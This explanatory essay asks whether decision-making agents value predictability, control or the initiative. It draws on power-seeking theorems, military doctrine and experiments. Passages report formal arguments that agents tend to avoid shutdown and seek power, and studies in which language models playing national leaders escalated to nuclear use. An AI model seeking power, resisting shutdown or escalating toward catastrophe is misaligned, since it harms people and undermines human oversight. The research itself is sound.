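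In one example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms that lead to several further states. Most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favor staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the lower bound on this proportion from one-half to three-quarters for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. Such an agent can remain forever in the shutdown state or in any of three others, so the best state to remain in is usually one of those three.

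Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function. But when the function is known, they are still counting its rearrangements, while the agent maximizes only the function it has. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and develops it in his working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favor a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Counting rearrangements is informative only if the process that produced the agent's goals could easily have produced the rearranged ones.

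Thorstad also objects that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, which is what arguments about catastrophe need. For example, an agent could want to keep its options open so that it is in the best position to save whales. His remaining objection is to the counting. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favor entering it. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents safe, provided the number of states would draw agents in. But if a capable agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose.

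## Planning limits, military organizations and the case for attacking first

So far, the convoy agent has calculated instantly and known the correct odds. Real planners have limited time and imperfect models, and either limitation can give them a reason to prefer a simpler environment.

### The cost of planning ahead

Suppose the agent will receive three reports on the road, each with two possible answers, and must prepare its response to every combination before the trucks leave. It needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans, and with ten reports it would need 1,024. Suppose each plan takes an hour to prepare, during which half a ton of cargo spoils. If the convoy has a plan for the combination that comes up, it delivers 20 tons more than if the drivers improvise. A plan is worth preparing only if the probability of its combination is above 0.5 / 20 = 0.025.

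If every answer is a coin flip, each combination has a probability of 0.125, so the agent prepares all eight plans. It gains 20 tons and loses 4 to spoilage, for a net gain of 16. If each report is instead independently 90% likely to give the answer the agent expects, the agent prepares one plan for no surprises and three for a single surprise. There is a 97.2% chance that one of these four plans will be the one it needs, and the expected net gain is 17.4 tons. The agent therefore does better with the more predictable reports, even if neither answer is better news than the other.

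This is the closest so far to a general reason for preferring low entropy. The more evenly probability is spread across outcomes, the more plans the agent needs to cover most of it. With ten reports that are each a coin flip, the agent needs 973 plans to cover 95% of the probability. If each report is 90% predictable, it needs 99.

But the advantage depends on how slowly the agent plans and when it has to plan. The table shows the net gain over improvising, in tons.

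| When and how fast the agent plans | Coin-flip answers | 90% predictable answers | Advantage of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure, one hour per plan | 16.00 | 17.44 | 1.44 |
| Before departure, six minutes per plan | 19.60 | 19.63 | 0.03 |
| After the reports arrive, one hour | 19.50 | 19.50 | 0 |

An agent that plans ten times faster loses almost all of its reason to prefer predictable reports. If it can wait for the answers and still respond in time, it needs only one plan and loses that reason entirely.

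Expected-utility theory already covers these cases, since cargo that spoils during planning counts the same as cargo that the militia stops. I. J. Good, who proved that free information cannot hurt a lone agent, used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. But deciding how much to plan also takes time. An agent might save that time with a rule of thumb such as "keep operations simple", and then follow the rule in some cases where a complicated operation would have delivered more.

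### Errors that build up over a long plan

An agent with unlimited time can still have a faulty model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes about the probability of any event on the next day, given today's situation and the agent's act. Let $R$ be the most that the agent can deliver in a day, and $H$ the length of the plan in days. Suppose the agent knows its starting situation and how much each act delivers in each situation. For any plan, the predicted total $\hat V$ and the true expected total $V$ then satisfy

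$$|\hat V - V| \le \varepsilon R\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The prediction for the first day is correct. The model's probabilities can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ on the second day, $2\varepsilon$ on the third, and so on, because the errors accumulate. Each day's error can change that day's expected delivery by at most $R$ times the error. Adding up these changes over all the days gives the bound. Computer scientists call results of this kind simulation lemmas, following Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh (2002). For an endless plan in which each day counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ replaces $H(H-1)/2$.

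Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $R$ is 100 tons. Over 10 days, the prediction can be wrong by up to 90 tons out of a possible 1,000. Over 30 days, it can be wrong by up to 870 out of 3,000. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice as large, because the agent may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. These are worst cases, and the errors often partly cancel.

A simpler environment helps if the agent can model it more accurately, since halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound. A better model of the existing environment would help just as much. Taking control can also make the model less accurate. If the agent watches the militia for a year and then attacks it, the agent's records show only how the militia behaved when nobody was attacking it, which may not predict how it will respond.

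An agent that can correct failures quickly also has less need for predictability. Suppose a plan has ten one-day steps, each with a 0.95 probability of working. If the agent can't detect a failed step, the plan succeeds with probability 0.60. If it notices each failure and can repeat the step the next day, it always finishes, in an average of 10.5 days instead of 10.

### From routines to attacks

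The organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March similarly argued in 1963 that firms avoid having to forecast distant events. Managers deal with problems as they arise and use contracts and industry customs to make other firms' behavior more dependable. James Thompson added in 1967 that organizations protect their core work from outside disturbances, for example by keeping stocks of materials.

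Posen applied this reasoning to armed forces. The resulting case for the offensive has five premises:

1. An army gets thousands of people to act together by training them in standard procedures.
2. Procedures work best in the circumstances their writers expected.
3. Units depend on one another for supplies, communications and reconnaissance, so one failure can cause others. In 1991, Iraqi headquarters used their radios so sparingly, to avoid American eavesdropping, that the army more or less fell apart.
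4. An army that attacks can carry out its own plan and stop the enemy from carrying out theirs.
5. Offensive operations bring the army more autonomy, a larger budget and more prestige.

The first four premises are about how to accomplish the mission, so they could also give a plain expected-utility maximizer a reason to attack. The fifth is about the organization's interests. These can overlap with the mission, since a larger budget buys more trucks, but officers may want the budget even when the trucks would do more good elsewhere. According to Miller's summary, for example, the political scientist Jack Snyder thinks militaries favor elaborate offensive doctrines partly to protect their autonomy, because civilians who can't understand the doctrines are less likely to interfere.

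Premise 4 is the hardest to defend because an attacker usually has to advance over ground it has not prepared. Before 1914, the German army could add railway capacity on its own side of the Belgian border but not on the Belgian side, where retreating defenders could also blow up the tracks. In the premise's favor, Scott Sagan, another political scientist whom Miller discusses, argues that attacking lets an army choose the time and place of battle and deny the enemy its preferred offensive.

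Suppose an operation succeeds only if each of five units does its part. If nothing disturbs them, each unit succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and the operation succeeds with probability 0.77. If the enemy strikes first, each unit's probability falls to 0.8 and the operation's to 0.33. Striking first would therefore more than double the chance of success if attacking did not disrupt the army's own units. But if advancing over unfamiliar ground lowers each unit's probability to 0.85, an attack succeeds with probability only 0.44. If the army could instead wait in prepared positions that keep each unit's probability at 0.9 even when the enemy strikes first, defending would succeed with probability 0.59.

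When coordination is fragile, small differences between units can lead to large differences between operations. This favors whichever option disturbs the units least, which may be the defensive one.

### The offensives of 1914

The First World War is the standard example of what can go wrong when armies favor the offensive. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, but that Europeans increasingly believed the opposite. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

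Some of the arguments for these doctrines were poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch imagined 2,000 attackers facing 1,000 defenders. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute, and if every man fires ten times, they fire 10,000 more. Foch concluded that better guns help the attacker. He left out that the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from cover.

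Van Evera explains how a belief in the offensive can make war more likely. The incentive to strike or mobilize first depends on how secretly a state can act, how much a secret start would shift the balance of forces, and how much valuable territory that shift would let it take or hold. The incentive disappears if secrecy is impossible or if a head start would not change which territory each side can hold. When attackers have the advantage, even a small head start can win a lot of territory.

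In July 1914, many leaders thought a lead of one to three days would matter. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Governments took some early measures in secret. Germany's plan called for an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress at Liège, which is one reason German mobilization meant war. According to Van Evera, rigid German and Russian plans, together with tight alliances, spread a crisis in the Balkans to the rest of Europe. An observer in Berlin reported that the German General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

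The evidence that these plans added risk is stronger than the evidence that a wish for certainty produced them. According to Van Evera, civilian leaders and the public shared the armies' faith in the offensive, so the habits of military organizations cannot be the whole explanation. Some German leaders also feared Russia's growing strength, which gave them a separate motive to attack early. And leaders who wrongly believe that an attack will succeed can calculate expected utility correctly and still choose to attack, so better evidence about the effect of machine guns on an attack might have done more to keep the peace than a greater tolerance of surprise.

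### An army that chose to defend

The French army of the 1920s and 1930s is harder for the organizational argument to explain, because it adopted a defensive doctrine, often associated with the Maginot Line. Posen tested organization theory against balance-of-power theory, which explains doctrine by the threats and opportunities a state faces abroad. He found balance-of-power theory more useful for France, Britain and Germany between the wars. France was weaker than Germany in population and industry, and a defensive doctrine suited a country that needed time for its allies to help.

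Elizabeth Kier disagrees with Posen about France and also rejects the idea that military interests favor the offensive. As Miller summarizes her 1997 study, either an offensive or a defensive doctrine can increase an army's autonomy, budget and prestige. The French Right wanted a professional army and the Left a conscript one, each as protection against the other. In 1928, France cut military service to one year. Kier argues that French officers, given their army's culture, could not imagine short-term conscripts carrying out an offensive.

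French officers still sought certainty. They trained for what they called the methodical battle, in which commanders closely controlled each step and the infantry advanced on the artillery's schedule. An army can therefore rely heavily on planning and procedure and still choose to defend. This approach also made the army less responsive. In 1940, the German army destroyed the better half of the French army in about six weeks, partly through fast, deep armored attacks that disrupted its coordination.

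A military doctrine may reduce uncertainty that comes from an army's own government rather than from the enemy. Miller counts at least a dozen changes in US Army doctrine during the twentieth century and attributes most of them, especially in the first half of the Cold War, to outside pressures. Toward the end of the Cold War, however, the Army also used doctrine to insulate itself from the government's changing defense policies. This gave officers a steadier idea of what to train for, but it could also leave the Army unprepared for the missions it was given. An agent that cared only about carrying out its government's policy would not want this kind of stability.

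### How officers and civilians write about strategy

Kimminau tested some of these ideas on American strategy documents from 1995 to 2000. He used content analysis, which turns the language of a text into numerical measures, to compare civilians with military officers and subgroups within each. He tested eight hypotheses, measuring how offensive the strategies were, how they treated uncertainty and how much they used history.

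The military texts were significantly more offense-oriented than comparable civilian ones, but the difference seemed large only in writing about doctrine. On national missile defense, the civilian texts were more offense-oriented. Military writers favored the offensive more when the subject was how to do something, while civilians favored it more when the subject was whether to do it. This pattern fits the idea that officers favor the offensive as a method, but fits poorly with the idea that they are more eager than civilians to use force.

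The results on uncertainty are harder to reconcile with the usual picture of the military. Civilians and officers included about the same amount of uncertainty when writing about analysis and operations. Civilians included significantly less than officers when writing about doctrine, but more when writing about missile defense. Kimminau suggests that groups may acknowledge more uncertainty where they feel competent or responsible.

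However, an officer who lists everything that could go wrong may dislike uncertainty and want to eliminate it, or he may have learned to work with it. Kimminau's results describe how Americans wrote about strategy in those years, so they are only indirect evidence about which plans the same people would choose in a war.

### Organizing to need less certainty

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld argues that an army without the information its task requires can either gather and process more, or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. He favors the redesign, which divides the task into parts and gives each to a unit with the resources and authority to act on its own. One of his examples is Napoleon's army, whose corps could march separately and hold off an enemy for a time without detailed orders. He contrasts it with the American command in Vietnam,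 whose headquarters demanded more information than they could use.

In the five-unit operation, the probability of success is 0.33 when the enemy strikes first and all five units have to succeed. If the army reorganizes so that any three are enough, that probability rises to 0.94, which is higher than the 0.77 the original army would achieve if it could strike first without disturbing its own units.

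The redesign also weakens the motive to attack. Striking first under ideal conditions adds 45 percentage points to the original army's probability of success, but only 6 to the reorganized army's.

Self-sufficient units have drawbacks too. Each needs its own guns, trucks and supplies, some of which will sit idle. Some tasks also require every unit. For example, an army may be unable to cross a river unless engineers, artillery and infantry all arrive together.

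### Armed forces run by AI systems

Replacing human commanders with AI systems would change some premises of the organizational argument more than others. A system whose only goal was its mission would seek autonomy, a larger budget or prestige only as a means to that goal, but the ministries and companies that built it would still have their own interests in all three.

The argument from routines might also be weaker. A system that can write a new plan in seconds and send it to every unit has less need for procedures that people must practice for months. But communications can still fail, models can still be wrong, and an enemy might jam the links between units or feed the units false data.

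Another problem is that units sharing the same software may all make the same mistake. Suppose five units each succeed with probability 0.8, but always succeed or fail together. The operation then succeeds with probability 0.8 whether it needs three units or all five. Independent units would do better if three are enough (0.94), but worse if all five are needed (0.33). Splitting an army into self-sufficient parts therefore helps much less if every part has the same weaknesses.

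Speed could weaken or strengthen the incentive to attack first. An army that responds quickly has less need to settle everything in advance. But if it can prepare an attack in hours with no visible mobilization, it can more easily achieve the secrecy Van Evera describes, and the incentive to move first may grow.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how existing AI systems behave in such situations by having the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

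At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because the simulation randomly escalated a lesser action to represent an accident. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal.

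The models' stated reasons resemble the arguments for acting early. Payne found reasoning about a window of opportunity and the need to act before the balance changed in every game about a shift in power. Claude often mentioned its credibility with other states. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, but in every game with a deadline. In one game, whoever held more territory after the fifteenth turn would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

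An agent that maximized its probability of winning might do the same, just as the convoy agent took the south road when the town needed 80 tons. But prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of human choice, also fits. It predicts that people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that the theory often predicted language models' choices too, and that a scenario's wording explained much of the variation in their appetite for risk. The evidence is mixed, however, as *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites a study by Ross and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had weaker biases of this kind.

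The rules of the crisis game also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and strategic nuclear threats had their full effect only after someone had used a tactical weapon. Territory was zero-sum, so neither side could gain by conceding it. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The leader profiles may also have influenced Gemini, which described its unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, because one of the two leaders it could play was described as unpredictable.

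The games provide little evidence that taking the initiative helped. The side labeled the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which Payne interprets as a modest first-mover advantage. But a fair coin would produce at least 10 heads in 18 tosses about 41% of the time, and the two sides moved simultaneously. Threats didn't bring much control either, since opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

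A much larger study found lower rates of escalation in single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the crisis-escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM).

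These percentages do not contradict Payne's, because a game contains many decisions. If each side had an independent 10% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 15 turns, at least one side would use one in 96% of games. The two studies also used different models, options and rules, so this calculation shows only that a low rate per decision can produce a high rate per game.

The consistency of the answers is better evidence of whether these models behave like expected-utility maximizers. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A maximizer with fixed beliefs and utilities would vary its answer only when options tied. But the study used a setting that makes a model's output partly random, so inconsistent answers don't prove that a model lacks a stable preference. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising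 North Korea, which could reflect different beliefs about that country's situation.

Differences in a model's recommendations are harder to explain by different beliefs or goals when only the language of the prompt changes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test that gave nine models the same fictional crisis after the same nine rounds of history and varied only the prompt's language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. If the language changes neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities, a plain expected-utility maximizer should make the same choice in both languages.

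None of these experiments gave the models an explicit utility function and checked whether they maximized it. Payne assumed that a rational player would seek its state's security, but he did not state this goal in the game. GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline could therefore be a mistake in pursuing victory, or a correct choice for a player that also wanted to avoid nuclear war. Its escalation under a deadline could reflect a calculation about winning, or imitation of the Cold War strategists in its training data. The results are a reason to be careful about using such models in a crisis, but they do not show whether an expected-utility maximizer would seek the initiative.

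## Telling a preference for means from a preference for its own sake

A convoy agent that takes the detour every week might be saving its trucks for later trips, or supplying a town that needs the first tons more than the last, or it might just dislike surprises. All of these agents would send the trucks the same way, so we couldn't infer an agent's reason from its routes. We first need to know in which situations an agent that values predictability for its own sake would choose differently.

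### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Computer scientists have built agents of this kind. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which acts earn the most reward, and rewarded the program for reaching familiar situations. At each step, the agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far in the current episode. Its reward for the next state $s_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that state:

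$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

The agent receives a reward close to zero for a likely state and a large penalty for an unlikely one. If the model is accurate, maximizing total reward amounts to minimizing the entropy of the states the agent visits.

This objective does not reward completing a mission. Suppose the last ten convoys delivered 50 tons eight times and 100 tons twice. Another 50 tons would score −0.3 bits and another 100 tons −2.3, so the agent would rather deliver 50. If it had no history and looked only at tonnage, it would value locking the depot and delivering nothing every week as much as delivering 50 tons every week by the detour.

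Even so, most of what these agents learned looked purposeful, because Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, falling blocks can fill the board in countless ways, so the agent can keep the game familiar only by clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly, as well as an agent rewarded for staying alive. A simulated robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

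Minimizing surprise can also require accepting some at first. In one game, the agent could escape its pursuers through doors that moved between episodes. The best policy was to endure an eventful search for the doors to reach a quiet room. The agent found this policy only when it also received a bonus for exploring.

We therefore learn little about why an agent plays Tetris well from seeing that it does. If blocks fell only when the player pressed a button, an agent that wanted to clear rows would press it, while one that wanted a familiar board would not.

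Developers can also combine the two motives by adding a weighted surprise term to the reward for a task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulation of this in energy management. With a weight of about 0.12, the agent settled on a policy that kept energy use steadier than an agent trained on the energy reward alone. The task by itself had not led the agent trained without the surprise term to make its environment as stable as it could have.

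### The dark room

The best-known theory that living things avoid surprise is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which partly inspired SMiRL. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is its probability under the organism's model of the world. An organism usually can't calculate this directly, so Friston proposes that it minimizes a quantity that is never smaller, the free energy:

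$$F = -\ln p(o) + D\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the organism's current belief about the hidden state of the world, and $D$ measures how far that belief is from the one it should hold after observing $o$. The organism can lower $F$ by improving its beliefs or by acting to get observations it expects.

Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on an animal's model. An animal whose body and brain lead it to expect food, warmth and movement would soon find a dark room very surprising.

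The reply works, but it makes the theory harder to distinguish from ordinary decision theory. Let $p^*(o)$ be the probabilities that the creature is built to expect. If $p^*(o)$ is proportional to $e^{U(o)}$, then

$$-E[\ln p^*(o)] = -E[U(o)] + \text{constant}$$

Minimizing expected surprise is then the same as maximizing expected utility. Such an agent "expects" a hundred tons to arrive in the sense that other agents want them to, and it doesn't object to a coin flip.

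The Tetris agent shows how expectations can serve as goals. Berseth and colleagues initially filled its memory with boards that showed a box or a checkerboard, and it arranged its blocks to resemble them. Without those boards, its expectations come only from its own recent history, and Friston's reply doesn't help. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it may find a trivial way to keep things predictable, and they expect it to do poorly at most Atari games.

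Free-energy theorists often add a second reply, which is that creatures also seek information. In one widely used version, the agent picks the act $A$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(A) = -E[\ln p^*(o)] - E\big[D\big(q(s \mid o, A)\,\|\,q(s \mid A)\big)\big]$$

The last term is the average amount the agent will learn about the hidden state. It lowers $G$ whether or not the agent can use what it learns, so this agent differs from a plain maximizer, in the opposite direction from SMiRL. Suppose $p^*$ is proportional to $e^{x/10}$, where $x$ is the number of tons delivered. One bit of information is then worth 6.9 tons to the agent. It prefers the south road's even chance of 100 or 20 tons to a certain 60 tons, because it will learn from the delivery whether the road was open.

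### Choosing fewer tons in every case

Suppose an agent subtracts 12 tons for each bit of entropy in the tonnage. It values the south road at 60 − 12 = 48 tons and takes the detour, as does the risk-averse agent with logarithmic utility.

The two agents choose differently when the possible results are close together. Suppose the south road delivers either 59 or 61 tons with equal probability. The logarithmic agent values the south road at almost exactly 60 tons and takes it. The entropy is still one bit, so the other agent values the south road at 48 tons and takes the detour, even though the detour delivers at least 9 tons less.

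No agent whose utility depends only on tonnage and rises with it would make that choice. The comparison is therefore a good test of aversion to surprise, because the tester doesn't need to know how risk-averse the agent is. But the test would miss an agent that gave up only half a ton per bit, so the tester should also try options that differ by less.

### Three tests on the convoy

Other tests can show which kind of predictability an agent values, or whether it values control instead. Each test must make the agent give up something else it values to get the predictability or control, because a plain maximizer may choose the more predictable of two equally good options.

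**Would it give anything up for information that cannot change what it does?** A tester could offer the convoy agent a perfect report on whether there is a storm at sea, when a storm is as likely as not. A storm at sea doesn't affect the roads, so a plain maximizer would not give up even one ton for the report. The tester has to be sure the report is useless to the agent. If supplies will arrive by ship next month, for example, the agent might use news of a storm to ration its fuel.

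**Would the agent give up some average tonnage to remove variance from a result that its objective counts linearly?** An agent that only wants the largest average tonnage would refuse to swap the south road's coin flip for a certain delivery of slightly less than 60 tons. This test is best run on the last trip, because even a risk-neutral agent may be cautious earlier to protect its trucks.

**Would it give up control once it had a trustworthy forecast?** Suppose the militia always blocks exactly one of two roads, with odds of five to three that it blocks the north road rather than the south. A garrison already on the south road uses 2 tons of supplies per trip, and a perfect forecast of the militia's position is available for 1 ton per trip. The convoy delivers 100 tons with either, so a plain maximizer dismisses the garrison and saves a ton per trip. The agent would have a good reason to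 keep the garrison if the militia sometimes blocked both roads, because a forecast can't open a road, or if the agent doubted that the forecasts would keep coming.

The table gives the results for five agents. The second subtracts 12 tons per bit of entropy in the tonnage. The third subtracts 12 tons per bit of entropy in everything it observes, including reports and the militia's position. The fourth minimizes expected free energy, as above. The fifth values having the garrison at 5 tons per trip, apart from anything the garrison does for the convoy.

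| Agent | Most it would give for the storm report | Most it would give for a certain 60 tons instead of the coin flip | Garrison after the forecast is offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | 0 | 0 | Dismisses it |
| Dislikes unpredictable tonnage | 0 | 12 | Dismisses it |
| Dislikes unpredictable observations | Would give 12 to avoid the report | 12 | Keeps it |
| Minimizes expected free energy | 6.9 | Would give 6.9 to keep the coin flip | Dismisses it |
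| Values control itself | 0 | 0 | Keeps it |

No single test separates all five. Paying for useless news would suggest curiosity, while an agent that hates surprises may refuse the same news even when it is free. The agent that dislikes unpredictable observations keeps the garrison because the militia would otherwise move between the roads. By the agent's own measure, that movement is surprising even when the agent has been told about it in advance. Berseth and colleagues note that a surprise-minimizing agent's behavior depends heavily on which observations its designers include.

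### When a hidden use could explain the choice

The tests are only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of what the agent can do. Suppose the agent gives up 3 tons to learn tonight, rather than tomorrow, whether the convoy got through. It can't affect the trucks, but it may also be deciding tonight whether to prepare a large storeroom or a small one, and preparing the right one saves 6 tons from spoiling. The news raises the average saving from 3 tons to 6, because without it the agent picks the right storeroom only half the time. A plain maximizer would therefore give up as much as 3 tons for the news, but a tester who didn't know about the storerooms would conclude that the agent wanted the news for its own sake.

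Ergin and Sarver prove that if an agent's preference for early resolution meets certain conditions of consistency, there is always some hidden action that would explain it. Their formula can be written in a simplified form as

$$V = \sum_M P(M)\,\max_\theta\,\big[W(M,\theta) - c(\theta)\big]$$

The agent first learns which menu of options $M$ it will face. It then takes a hidden action $\theta$, which lowers its utility by $c(\theta)$, and finally chooses from the menu. $W(M,\theta)$ is the expected utility of this choice. The agent prefers to learn the menu early because it can then choose a hidden action that suits the menu.

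Ramsey's graph, in which each act's expected utility is a straight line, illustrates the idea behind the proof. A preference for early news makes the value of a prospect convex in its probabilities. A convex curve is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and each line can represent the expected utility of one hidden action. An observer can therefore always find a set of actions that would have produced the preference, although the theorem doesn't show that the agent really takes any of them.

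Ergin and Sarver use school admissions to show that different hidden actions can still have different consequences. A student has to rank two schools before she knows whether one of them will turn her away, and she would like to find out first. The admissions system gives her no reason to misreport her ranking, so knowing the other students' rankings can't help her get a better place. But she might want to buy a house near the school she'll attend, or avoid the effort of comparing schools if she will have no choice. Running the admissions process earlier would help her if she wants to buy the house, but not if she wants to save effort. To save her that effort, the schools would have to let students choose in turn.

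A tester could separate those two explanations by changing the date. But there may be other explanations, and Ergin and Sarver allow the hidden action to be psychological, such as preparing oneself for bad news. It is then hard to distinguish wanting information as a means from wanting it for its own sake.

The same problem arises for an agent that prefers late news. In Ergin and Sarver's 2012 version of the paper, a hidden action by a hostile "nature" can represent this preference. The agent wants the news to come after nature has acted, so that nature can't use it. Ergin and Sarver use this to describe pessimism and do not suggest that such an opponent exists. The convoy agent, however, does have an opponent, the militia. If an informant at the depot tells the militia everything, the agent has an ordinary reason to want some facts to stay unsettled until the trucks have left.

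Whether a test can reveal an agent's motive depends mostly on whether the tester knows the agent's objective. If the objective is to maximize tons delivered and the last delivery has already reached the town, no hidden action can change the total. An agent that would still give up some of those tons to learn the total an hour sooner isn't maximizing tonnage. If the tester only suspects that the objective is tonnage, the agent might be giving up tons to serve another objective. Behavior can rule out a particular objective in a particular situation, but not every objective an agent might have.

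### What people give up for control and early news

People are useful test cases because they can explain their choices and because experimenters can remove some of the hidden practical benefits of those choices. But several experiments that seem to show an intrinsic preference still gave participants a practical reason to choose as they did.

Psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, asked 24 students to choose between pairs of imaginary slot machines that paid out colored tokens. In some pairs, both machines had the same odds, and in others they favored different colors. After choosing a pair, each student could play only those two machines for six rounds. When both pairs had the same average payoff, the students chose the pair with different odds significantly more often than chance, even though the entropy of the results was 0.88 bits in every case. In a second experiment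 with another 24 students, this preference disappeared when a computer chose between the two machines for them.

The psychologists concluded that flexible control may be valuable in itself. But the tokens' values changed from time to time, always after a student had committed to a pair of machines. Only students whose machines favored different colors, rather than being identical, could respond by switching machines. Flexible control therefore had ordinary option value, because it let students act on later news.

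The choices between pairs with unequal average payoffs fit the same explanation. In some, the identical machines were each worth $2.30 per play, while the two different machines were worth $2.30 and $1.60, an average of $1.95. A student who always played the better machine could earn $2.30 per play with either pair, and the students showed no significant preference. When the identical machines were each worth only $1.60, the students strongly preferred the other pair, as a plain maximizer would.

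In the choices with equal payoffs, students earned almost the same with both kinds of pairs, which suggests that being able to switch was worth little. All the money was imaginary. The psychologists acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the token values had never changed, and an experiment with fixed values would better test whether control matters for its own sake.

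The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published a more careful experiment in 2014. Their subjects could keep the right to make a decision or delegate it to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to delegate. At that level of effort, a subject should be indifferent between the gamble from keeping the decision and the gamble from delegating it. Later, the same subjects valued both gambles with no decision attached. Most of them valued the gamble from delegating more highly, so they had been accepting a worse gamble to keep control.

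Risk aversion can't easily explain this result, because each subject valued both gambles. A similar method would work for a commander who insists on choosing the route himself. We could find out how many tons his deputy would have to deliver on average before he let her choose, and then ask him to compare the two sets of deliveries without telling him who had chosen the routes.

*Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?* reports that most subjects preferred uncertainty to be resolved early. But early news about money helps people plan, and Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, argue that experiments with payments in money can't isolate an intrinsic preference for early resolution.

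They therefore replaced money with time. Their 61 participants, most of them students in Berlin, came back to the laboratory for two 90-minute sessions, spent partly watching YouTube and partly on a deliberately dull task of moving sliders on a screen. A coin toss determined whether they would watch YouTube for 85 minutes or 5 in the last session. Participants could have the coin tossed five weeks ahead or just before that session, and the experimenters varied how much YouTube time participants had to give up in the first session to get the early toss.

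On average, participants would give up 4.52% of their expected viewing time, or a little over four minutes out of 95, to have the toss early. The median was zero. About 59% were roughly indifferent, 26% would give up between 2% and 10%, and 15% would give up more. Two people would give up more than a third of their time, and nobody strongly preferred the late toss.

Meissner and Pfeiffer treat the average as an upper bound, because some participants might still have found a use for knowing early how long they would be watching videos in five weeks. A minority of people may want early news for its own sake, but the result gives little support to the idea that this preference is a basic feature of choice. Many asset-pricing models assume that people would give up more than 20% of their consumption to resolve uncertainty early.

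Those models also tie the preference for early news to people's attitudes toward risk and toward spreading consumption over time. Meissner and Pfeiffer measured these attitudes separately and found that predictions based on them had no significant correlation with how much participants would give up for early news. In the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), the correlation was negative. An agent's attitude toward risk may therefore be a poor guide to whether it wants early news.

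### AI agents that wanted to know how they were scored

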